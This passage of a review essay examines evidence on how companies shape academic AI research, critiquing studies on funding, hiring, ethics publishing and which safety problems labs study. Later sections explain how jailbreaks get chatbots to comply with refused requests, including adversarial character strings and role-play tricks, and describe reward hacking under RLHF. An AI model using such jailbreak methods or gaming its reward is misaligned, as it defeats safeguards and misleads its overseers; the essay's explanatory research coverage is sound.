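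The fixed threshold of ten documents favours whichever sector publishes more. Suppose universities publish ten times as many papers as companies, both devote the same share of their papers to a topic, and the number of papers on that topic grows by 50% a year in each sector. Companies would reach any given number of papers about 5.7 years after universities, despite equal interest. The study is therefore not evidence that academic interest rose faster. It does suggest that universities usually had at least a small literature on a topic before companies did, so few topics can have started entirely in company papers.

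### Joint papers and company funding

Joint papers give companies a more direct way to influence university research. A company might supply a dataset, and a doctoral student might then spend years on the problem it was collected for. Klinger and colleagues found that 60% of papers with a company author also had an author from an educational institution. In computer vision, Kotseruba and colleagues found that joint papers grew from 15% of the total in 2010 to 37% in 2019.

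But a professor can also bring a topic to a company. Author lists don't show who proposed the project, and at AAAI and IJCAI academic researchers led most of the papers with both university and company authors. A better test would check whether university researchers move toward a company's topics after their first joint paper with it, compared with similar colleagues who never worked with a company.

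Companies tend to collaborate with prominent universities. Klinger and colleagues ranked universities by how much they published with companies. AI papers from the top ten universities, which include Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT, averaged 23.4 citations, against 10.3 for institutions ranked below 500. If other universities follow these institutions, companies could influence much of the field through a few partners. Klinger and colleagues consider this possible, but they acknowledge that they assumed, rather than tested, that companies were shaping the field.

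Papers with industry funding also receive more citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each.

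| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index ÷ papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 11.9% |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 3.5% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 1.9% |

Dividing a group's h-index by its number of papers favors small groups. Suppose that in each of two groups, 5% of papers have at least 200 citations and 2% have at least 500. A group of 4,000 papers would have 200 papers with at least 200 citations, so its h-index would be 200, or 5% of its number of papers. A group of 25,000 papers would have 500 with at least 500 citations, so its h-index would be 500, or 2% of its number of papers. The smaller group would score 2.5 times as high, although its papers are no better cited.

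The medians don't have this problem, and the median industry-funded paper still had about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding. Funding type explains less than 2% of the variation in citations between individual papers, though. The researchers report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation.

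The researchers also call industry-funded work insular because it cites other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups. But papers with other funding and unfunded papers cited their own groups even more disproportionately, so industry-funded work was the least insular of the three by this measure. Its references were slightly more recent, averaging 4.79 years old, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and just over 5 for unfunded papers. A difference of about three months is too small to suggest that company money makes researchers abandon older ideas.

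These figures don't show what funded researchers would have studied without the money, because companies may give grants to people who already work on the topics they want. A study could test this by comparing applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed the same grant. If the two groups worked on similar topics before the decision and diverged afterwards, the grant would be the likely cause.

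### Computing power and released models

Universities have lost most of their role in building large models. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable machine learning models and counted a model as large if it was trained with more computing power than about three quarters of models from the same period. Academic labs built around 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone were building 81% of them.

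This limits how far some company topics, such as methods for training large models, can spread. University groups can still study a model that a company has released, and many do. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

BERT is one of the clearer cases of a company affecting what other researchers study, since nobody outside Google could have examined the model if Google had kept it private. But the count includes papers by company researchers, and some of the academic authors might otherwise have studied a different language model. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had released one, ELMo, earlier the same year. Google's release of BERT clearly affected which model people studied,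 but it is harder to tell whether it led people to study language models instead of something else.

Research that needs a lot of computing also seems to draw less on academic work. Zhao and colleagues found that 642 language-processing papers mentioning graphics processors or similar hardware cited academic research less than other papers did, even compared with papers of similar date, team size and number of references. The pattern also held for the papers written entirely by academics. Universities may therefore be most open to company influence on topics where they depend on company models and tools.

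### Hiring

Companies now recruit most new AI doctoral graduates. According to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Zhao and colleagues, 40.9% of new graduates went into industry and 41.6% into academia in 2011. By 2022, 70.7% went into industry and 20.0% into academia. These figures cover only new graduates, so they don't show how many professors left for companies.

Industry affiliations have also become more common among established researchers. Kotseruba and colleagues used co-authorship networks to identify the 100 most central authors in computer vision each year. About 20% of them had an industry affiliation in 2010 and nearly 60% in 2019. Some of these authors kept a university post, since the share of all authors with both kinds of affiliation grew from under 1% to 9% over the same period.

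Hiring could steer university research if students chose thesis topics that would help them get company jobs. A working group of the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, warned in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) that closer ties with industry could change the topics that faculty and students pursue, for better or worse. The group did not measure this effect. Testing whether hiring steers topics would require data on how students chose them, not just on where they later worked.

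Hiring can also carry topics from universities to companies. *The Future of Computing Research* (2016), an earlier white paper from a meeting the Consortium co-sponsored, describes companies recruiting professors and sometimes whole research groups. According to the paper, this usually happened once an academic area had matured enough to be relevant to industry, and recent examples included computer vision, speech and language.

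### What university researchers say

Interviews can show why researchers chose their topics, which publication records leave out. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) interviewed 90 academics in university-based AI research networks. The academics used companies' interest to pursue their own research goals, but at times they put those goals second to what companies wanted. The second finding is direct evidence that companies steer academic research, because it concerns what the researchers would otherwise have done.

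Companies also influenced researchers less directly. Berman and colleagues found that researchers had adopted technology firms' commercial thinking and preferred results that would scale and transfer across many applications. A researcher with this preference might choose to work on a general method rather than a tool for one hospital, even if no company had asked for it. National funders and university leaders also encouraged companies to invest in AI research, so some of what looks like company influence began as public policy.

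Ninety interviews can show that companies sometimes change what academics work on, but they can't reliably show how often this happens across the field. People in research networks may have more contact with companies than other academics. Interviewees may also play down company influence, or fail to notice it if they have come to share a company's view of what makes a good problem.

### Where GANs, adversarial examples and deep RL came from

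Both sectors may have responded to the same breakthroughs, with companies moving faster, or companies may have hired the people who started the trends. Either could make it look as if universities followed companies. For the methods behind Hagendorff and Meding's two words, the affiliations on the early papers help to test these explanations.

| Method | Early paper | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
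| Adversarial examples | *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) | Google, Facebook, New York University, University of Montréal |
| Deep RL | *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) | DeepMind |
| Generative adversarial networks (GANs) | *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) | University of Montréal |

GANs fit the hiring explanation best. "Generative Adversarial Nets" lists no company among its affiliations, and Ian Goodfellow, the first author, joined Google afterwards. The acknowledgements mention a Google fellowship for Goodfellow, so a count based on funding could class the paper as industry-funded. But the fellowship dates from 2013, before GANs existed, so Google can't have awarded it for work on them. Company support for a researcher therefore doesn't prove that the company chose the topic.

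Google helped make adversarial examples a central topic in deep learning, but universities had already studied the underlying problem for years. Google employees wrote the 2013 paper on them with academics, and a Google team that by then included Goodfellow published an influential explanation of the effect a year later. Researchers at the University of Cagliari and other universities also published attacks on machine learning systems in 2013, when academic work on fooling spam filters was about a decade old.

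Deep RL is the strongest example of companies leading a topic. DeepMind's 2013 program learned to play several Atari games from the images on the screen, and the company's later successes brought the subject far more attention. But the program also built on university research. It used Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins developed in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, and the games came from a test collection developed largely at the University of Alberta. An earlier company contribution came from Gerald Tesauro at IBM, who combined RL with a neural network to play backgammon in the early 1990s.

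All three methods also benefited from a breakthrough that both universities and companies could see. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto showed that a deep neural network could recognise images far better than earlier methods. Google hired all three researchers the following year, and Sutskever was among the Google researchers who co-wrote the 2013 paper on adversarial examples. A shared breakthrough and hiring can both contribute to the same company paper, so it is hard to measure precisely how much each contributed.

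The topics' origins show that companies didn't simply invent them for universities to copy, but companies could still have steered academic research after the methods appeared. If academics took up deep RL because DeepMind's results impressed them, a company did change what they studied, though an equally impressive result from a university might have had the same effect. As a form of commercial influence, this is less troubling than academics changing topic to win a company grant, because it depends on the quality of the result rather than on who paid for it.

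### A comparison with social media research

Research on social media is a useful comparison because companies have an obvious interest in which questions researchers ask. Research on a platform's design could show that the company contributes to the spread of false news, while research on how users spread it draws attention to the users instead. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

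The researchers then grouped the articles by shared references, which produced five topics. In mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, the share of articles with industry ties was close to the overall share. Ties were more common than overall in work on misinformation sharing, which included many experiments on people sharing false headlines, and sparse in work on platform dynamics. There were nearly twice as many articles on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, although they received about half as many citations each.

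One would expect this pattern if companies steered researchers away from studying the design of their products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether industry ties changed scientists' priorities or companies chose scientists whose priorities already suited them. The same uncertainty affects nearly all the evidence from machine learning.

A company can change a field's mix of topics by funding scientists who already study what it favors, even if nobody changes topic. Suppose 50 researchers study users and 50 study platform design, and each publishes two papers a year. A company then funds 20 of those who study users, which lets each of them publish four. The first group now publishes 140 papers a year and the second 100, so the share of papers about users rises from 50% to 58%. If surveyed, all of these researchers could truthfully say that they had not changed their plans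 for the company.

Industry support for social media research was concentrated among a small share of authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted the years in which each author had funding from or collaborated with each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with industry ties also served as editors and reviewers, which could give company-friendly topics a further advantage, though the study did not test whether they favoured any topic.

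The comparison with social media research is limited because those researchers often need a platform's permission to get data or run an experiment, while many machine learning problems require only public data and modest hardware. The comparison is closest for research on commercial AI models, since companies also control access to them.

The study also suggests that counts of industry-funded machine learning papers may miss many of them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that published acknowledgements and public lists of awards showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If acknowledgements in machine learning are even half as incomplete, the estimate that industry funded 10% of papers at leading conferences is far too low.

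## Company attention to ethics, bias and deployed systems

Companies have reason to avoid research on ethics, bias and the effects of products already in use, because the findings can embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. The evidence that they avoid it is mixed. Compared with universities, companies devote a larger share of their papers to making AI systems safe and reliable, but appear to devote a smaller share to ethics and bias. Both publish little on the risks of deployed systems.

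### Social impact terms

Hagendorff and Meding checked whether company papers at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR discuss effects on society less often. They took their social impact terms from a NeurIPS 2020 subject category that covered safety, fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy, anonymity and security, and added "ethic" and "explainab" to match any word built on those stems. They counted a paper if any term appeared anywhere in it, including the references, as they did with "adversarial".

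The share of papers with a social impact term rose by about three percentage points a year. In the preprint, the share was 3.1 points lower for industry papers than for academic ones (95% confidence interval: 0.2 to 6.0, p = 0.034). In the journal version, which used corrected lists of institutions, the gap was 2.6 points (−0.3 to 5.6, p = 0.077). The two estimates are nearly the same, but only the preprint's is significant at the 5% level. Mixed papers in the preprint had almost exactly the same share as academic ones.

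Both versions conclude that industry does not lag behind academia, but a non-significant gap doesn't show that two groups are equal. The journal version's interval includes both no gap and industry being 5.6 points lower. To show equality, the researchers would have had to decide the largest gap that would be unimportant, say two points in either direction, and then show that the whole interval fell within that range.

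Dividing the 3-point gap on social impact terms by the yearly rise puts academia nine months to a year ahead, close to industry's lead of about one year on "adversarial" and "reinforcement". Hagendorff and Meding interpret the 11-point gap on those two words as industry setting trends, and the 3-point gap as rough equality. The 11-point gap is much more certain, but if it amounts to a lead worth reporting, the smaller gap may too.

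Combining all the terms can also hide opposite differences. In the invented example below, no paper contains terms from both rows.

| Invented shares of papers | Industry | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| "Privacy" or "security" | 12% | 8% |
| "Fairness" or "ethic" | 4% | 10% |
| Any of the four | 16% | 18% |

The combined gap is only two points, although academic papers mention fairness or ethics two and a half times as often as industry papers. This is plausible because privacy and security have obvious commercial value. Industry's interest in adversarial attacks could also raise its count, because several well-known papers on attacks appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. A paper that cites one of them can match two social impact terms, "security" and "privacy", without discussing society.

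The journal article also lists "safety" among the terms, although the program searched only for "AI safety". A paper on preventing robots from injuring people would match "safety" but might never use the longer phrase. Any paper that cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited 2016 research agenda, would match "AI safety" whatever its subject. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much safety research either group does.

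### What five companies and six universities publish

Strauss and colleagues classified papers by subject, which avoids counting passing mentions. They compared papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with those by Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

1. The researchers searched the open database OpenAlex for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model" and "GPT", and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave 9,439 papers on generative AI.
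2. They kept papers that contained at least one of 23 terms, such as "safety", "bias" and "testing". About half did.
3. A language model judged which of these papers were really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178.
4. A language model then read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias.

With fractional counting, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. These percentages are hard to reproduce from the study's tables, which list 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers as "all" generative AI research. Those figures must exclude the safety papers, because the total reaches 9,439 only when the safety papers are added. The full totals before fractional counting are therefore 6,899 university papers and 2,540 company papers.

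Within safety and reliability, the companies concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation. The universities had far more citations for work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues state that only academic researchers now give ethics and bias any attention. Their charts can't support that, because they leave out the number for any category with fewer than 10 papers, so a missing number may not mean zero.

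Allowing only one category per paper may also hide some company work on bias. A company paper that tests a model for racial bias could go under testing and evaluation, and one that trains a model to be less biased could go under alignment. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily. They had a category for such traits, but several papers on sycophancy and persuasion ended up in alignment and elsewhere.

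The classification is hard to check because the study names three different OpenAI models in different places as the classifier and reports no comparison with human labels. Uneven errors could therefore have created or hidden a difference of a few percentage points. The general finding that universities do relatively more work on ethics is still credible, because Klinger and colleagues, using a different method and mostly earlier papers, found that law and ethics were over-represented in papers without a company author.

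### High-risk uses of deployed systems

Deployment-stage research studies how AI systems behave and affect people once they are in use. To measure it, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to eight high-risk areas. They found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output). The table gives their counts for each area, with the percentage of the group's papers in brackets.

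| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
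| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Medicine and misinformation account for the entire difference between the sectors. The remaining areas make up about 3.5% of company papers and 3.2% of university papers. Some of the universities run medical schools and hospitals, which probably explains part of the gap in medicine. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and errors are an obvious problem for customers.

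The word lists match some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones. The medical list consists of "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it matches a paper on a tool that helps clinicians write notes, even if the paper doesn't discuss the risks. The language model classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety and reliability research. But the medical list would miss a paper that refers only to "patients", and the behaviour list includes "addictive" and "persuasion" but not "loneliness" or "companion". The 4% and 6% therefore roughly measure interest in certain subjects, not how much research examines harm.

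Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to AI systems or on the relationships people form with them. Only four papers covered moderation and filtering, and two were about screening advertisements for Google. Even if better word lists doubled or tripled the totals, these areas would still be a small part of either sector's research.

### Whose papers the study includes

The company results are mainly about Google. Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, wrote 969 (63%) of the 1,527 company papers after fractional counting. Meta has only 64, probably in part because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website. Companies outside the sample may have different priorities. IBM, for example, released a free toolkit for detecting bias in machine learning models in 2018.

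The six universities are also an unusual group, since all are prominent American research universities. Their papers can come from departments of law, medicine or public policy that have no equivalent at most AI companies. Comparing whole universities with companies is a reasonable way to find out who produces research on bias, but comparing companies with computer science departments would better show whether working for a company changes what a computer scientist studies.

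The researchers note that their data seem to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The data include only an earlier version, without citation data. Including the paper would raise OpenAI's citation total by almost three quarters and make company citations even more concentrated on alignment.

The study also excludes system cards, the reports that companies release with new models. These often include tests for bias, persuasion and misuse. Excluding them makes the comparison with university papers more consistent, since system cards aren't peer reviewed and partly serve to present a product. But it also omits one of the main places where companies publish findings about these risks.

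### Commercial motives and existential risk

Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of deployed systems partly on commercial incentives. A company that publishes evidence of harm may lose customers or help people who are suing it. They cite nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers, and other lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They also blame a philosophy centred on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In their view, this philosophy treats the model itself as the source of danger and so directs attention toward alignment and testing before release.

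The study doesn't test either explanation. Commercial incentives are consistent with the companies' relatively strong interest in accuracy, but they can't fully explain the low share of papers on high-risk areas, because universities had no product to protect and still devoted only 6% of their papers to those areas. Universities may publish little on them because companies hold the records of how people use AI systems. Lack of access can't explain the companies' own low share, but fear of lawsuits is a reasonable explanation.

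If concern about existential risk explains why companies neglect deployed systems, the neglect should be greater at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where that concern has been more prominent, than at Meta or Microsoft. The published table cannot be used to test this because it combines all five companies, and 67 papers would be too few for a precise comparison even if they were separated by company.

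### What companies can say in reply

Research papers are an incomplete record of companies' work on deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that developers revise their models in response to users' experience and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies also publish reports on misuse. A 2025 report from Anthropic described people using its model, Claude, for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts.

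Companies have also begun to publish studies of how people use their products. Anthropic's tool Clio analyses large numbers of conversations while protecting users' privacy, and the company has used conversation data to study which values Claude expresses. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app but not businesses that build products on its models. This omission matters because those businesses may remove or weaken safeguards.

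Research on wellbeing addresses the gap on relationships and dependence more directly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than three million conversations and ran a 28-day experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Very heavy users reported more dependence. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused dependence, since people already prone to it may have used the chatbot more.

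*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed subjects such as relationships. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a rate that low could affect many of them.

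These studies show that companies investigate some unflattering questions about their products. But the companies choose the questions and decide which results to release, and outsiders generally can't reanalyse the private conversations.

Researchers have also asked company employees about ethics work that companies don't publish. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical papers on how companies try to develop AI responsibly. Academics helped write 87% of them, and people from industry helped write about 20%. Most of the research consists of conversations with practitioners, and the workshop studies averaged 12 participants. Such research can show what employees try to do and what gets in their way, but it is a poor guide to how well their efforts work or how common they are.

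### Responsible AI research across all firms

Many companies that use AI are much smaller than the five in the previous comparison. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) examined about 680,000 papers from firms with at least one AI patent and 5.3 million from 100 leading American universities, all from 2010 to 2022. They defined responsible AI research as work on the ethical, social and legal side of AI, and identified it with a trained classifier and a keyword search.

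The researchers report that nearly 90% of the firms published no such research. Among firms with at least one AI paper, 11.2% did what the researchers consider a substantive amount. They call the results alarming, but the percentage of firms is a poor measure of industry's overall attention because it gives a start-up with one patent the same weight as Google.

For example, suppose 90 firms publish one AI paper each and ten firms publish 1,000 each, and every paper has a 2% chance of being about responsible AI. About two of the small firms and all ten large ones would have at least one responsible AI paper. The other 88% of firms would have none, even though small and large firms were equally interested in the subject.

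Ahmed and colleagues found that leading AI firms produced much less responsible AI research than conventional AI research, and less than leading universities did. Companies were also much more prominent at conventional AI conferences than at those devoted to responsible AI. Companies' responsible AI abstracts focused less on moral considerations, environmental concerns and ethical consequences. The results cover only peer-reviewed work and end in 2022, so they exclude studies that companies have since published on their own websites.

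The study also found that company patents rarely cite responsible AI research, and presented this as a sign that companies seldom use such research in their inventions. Patent citations are weak evidence for that, because a company could read a paper on bias and decide not to sell a product, which would leave no patent. The AI patent data also end in 2018, the year the responsible AI conference data begin, so hardly any of those patents could have cited the conference papers.

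Ahmed and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the 16% and 12% that Strauss and colleagues report, since companies are behind universities in one study and ahead in the other. The results probably differ mainly because the studies count different research. Much of what Strauss and colleagues call safety and reliability is alignment and model testing, while Ahmed and colleagues focus on ethics, law and society. Company participation may also have been growing. Ahmed and colleagues cite a figure from the 2022 AI Index that papers with an industry author at leading responsible AI conferences rose by 71% in a year, although a large percentage rise is easier from a small base.

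### The split between safety and ethics research

So whether companies seem to lead or lag depends partly on whether a study counts safety or ethics, and researchers in the two areas often work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this separation at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329. Of these 6,442 papers, 45% contained only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", 46% contained only ethics keywords, and 9.5% contained both.

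Some of the separation between safety and ethics research comes from disagreement about priorities. Critics of safety research argue that its focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of ethics research argue that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to put into practice. Roytburg and Miller side with neither group and argue that the fields need each other.

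The study also found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field, either safety or ethics. This figure probably overstates the division, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) match the overall figure exactly if there are only two groups, so the study apparently either assigned these mixed authors to one field or left them out.

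If the study assigned researchers to a field by the topic of most of their papers, including joint ones, it would tend to put co-authors in the same group. Suppose a safety researcher and an ethics researcher each have one earlier paper in their own field, then write two safety papers together. Most of the ethics researcher's papers are now about safety, so the study would count the collaboration as one between two safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller tested their results by shuffling the labels at random, but this can't correct the problem, because shuffled labels no longer depend on joint papers.

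The study's finding that a few people connect the two fields is also weaker than it sounds. The 1% of authors with the most connections lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration arises because prolific authors connect researchers regardless of field. Another test gives more convincing evidence of a real but moderate separation between the fields. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

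The study suggests another reason companies may publish little on ethics, though it doesn't compare companies with universities. A company that hires alignment researchers and then recruits their former co-authors would end up with few people who work on bias, even if nobody there wanted to avoid the subject. Commercial motives could still affect which researchers the company hired first.

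## Which technical safety problems companies publish on

Strauss and colleagues found that company safety papers concentrate on alignment and testing, but companies publish far more on some problems within those areas than on others. From January 2022 to July 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote mainly about human feedback and interpretability. They wrote very little about models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, or new designs that would be safe from the start. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting these three problems. Their prediction was wrong for the deliberately misbehaving models and probably right for new designs, but there is too little evidence to judge it for interactions.

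### From adversarial examples to jailbreaks

Early work on adversarial examples mostly concerned image recognition. Chatbots became a new target because developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks are simple tricks, such as asking the model to play a character who would answer. Others adapt the method used on images. A letter can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so the attacker adds a string of characters to the request and works out which replacements would make a compliant answer more likely. After many rounds, the string may look like gibberish to a person and still get the model to comply.

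Safety researchers classify these attacks as robustness problems, where robustness means how well a system performs on unusual inputs. Robustness also covers accidents. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has learned to stop at red octagons and then encounters a stop sign of a different colour or shape.

Jailbreaks are still a priority for at least one company. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. The goal covered jailbreaks of the classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic marked it as complete on October 6, nearly three months early, based on a test that the company set and judged itself. The test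 compared an automated system with the bounties Anthropic had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

Companies may never publish such work, since describing an attack could help the people the classifiers are meant to stop. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues suspected that companies do more robustness research than they publish.

### From reinforcement learning to human feedback

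Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on scores learned from people's choices. Developers now use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
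2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.
3. RL adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

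The reward model only approximates people's judgement, and that judgement is sometimes wrong. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the chatbot may learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. This is an example of reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The problem gets harder as models take on work that raters can't check. Researchers have therefore tried to support the raters, for example by having one AI system judge another's answers against written principles, or by having two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

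### Safety research before chatbots

Before chatbots became widespread, safety research focused much more on adversarial examples than on reinforcement learning. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) mapped research on robustness, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a system infer what people want). Using the CSET research clusters that Toney and Probasco later searched, they found 42 AI clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of their keywords. They then read titles and abstracts and discarded the clusters that were mostly about something else, which left eight.

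| Area | Clusters | Papers | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Adversarial examples |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | Making neural networks easier to understand |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | Robots that learn from people |

The largest cluster had 4,406 papers, nearly all on creating adversarial examples or defending against them. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017, in the middle of the period that Hagendorff and Meding studied. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of work on adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

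Their choice of keywords probably made the topic look more dominant than it was. They searched for "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but left out "distributional shift", the usual term for when a model is given data unlike its training data, because researchers use it in many areas of machine learning. This made clusters on accidental failures harder to find than clusters on attacks.

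Reward learning fit less neatly into safety research. Much of the work in those clusters aimed to make robots respond better to individual users, and Toner and Acharya were unsure how much of it mattered for safety. They also note that some reward learning papers may be in ordinary deep RL clusters, which they did not count. The eight clusters held 15,197 papers in total, less than 1% of the 1.9 million in AI clusters. The study compares countries, so it can't show which of these papers came from companies.

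### The 80 papers

Delaney and colleagues looked only at companies' research on what they call safe AI development, meaning technical work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They reviewed the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand and searched arXiv for papers with safety-related words in the title. They found 80 papers, assigned each to the best-fitting category, and used a language model to check their choices. The last column of the table gives their forecast for the next few years.

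| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Share | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% | Stays high |
| Interpretability | Turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 19 | 24% | Stays high |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Stays high |
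| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% | Stays high |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | Get models to report what they have learned accurately | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | Find alternatives to deep learning that are safer in principle | 2 | 3% | Stays low |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
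| Model organisms | Train simple models to misbehave, then study them | 1 | 1% | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% | Stays low |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, which is too many to be an accident of how the papers were classified. The order of the smaller categories means little, because reclassifying two papers would change it.

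A single company can also account for most of a category. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although they count 19 elsewhere in the same report. Anthropic wrote more than 60% of the papers by either count, so interpretability's 24% share reflects Anthropic's interests more than a priority common to all three companies.

The count of zero for multi-agent safety is partly due to how the search was done. DeepMind had published *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the title of a later version, *Melting Pot 2.0*, contained none of the search terms. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. The company was clearly interested in how AI systems interact, even if it did not present the work as safety research.

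Among papers in the three areas that both studies cover, robustness accounts for 17% of the company papers, compared with 40% of the papers in Toner and Acharya's clusters. Human feedback accounts for 52% of these company papers, while reward learning, its closest counterpart, accounts for 27% of the cluster papers. This doesn't mean that companies care less about robustness than universities do, because the clusters include company papers and end before ChatGPT's release. Delaney and colleagues also counted only papers linked to large-scale risks, which would exclude many papers on fooling image classifiers.

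### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

To explain the pattern, Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives a company might have to work on a problem. All three favor research on human feedback.

- Reputation: RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users, so it reduces the risk of an embarrassing incident.
- Regulation: RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to produce material that the law may forbid, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes.
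- Usefulness: RLHF makes a chatbot respond to what the user is asking for. Without it, a language model tends simply to continue the text. This is the largest benefit to the company.

The incentives differ within the category. RLHF improves a product straight away, while debate between AI systems may need years of research before it does. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to focus on the methods closest to use. This prediction is more informative than the 39% total because it implies that companies could publish heavily on human feedback and still neglect how to judge work that people can't check.

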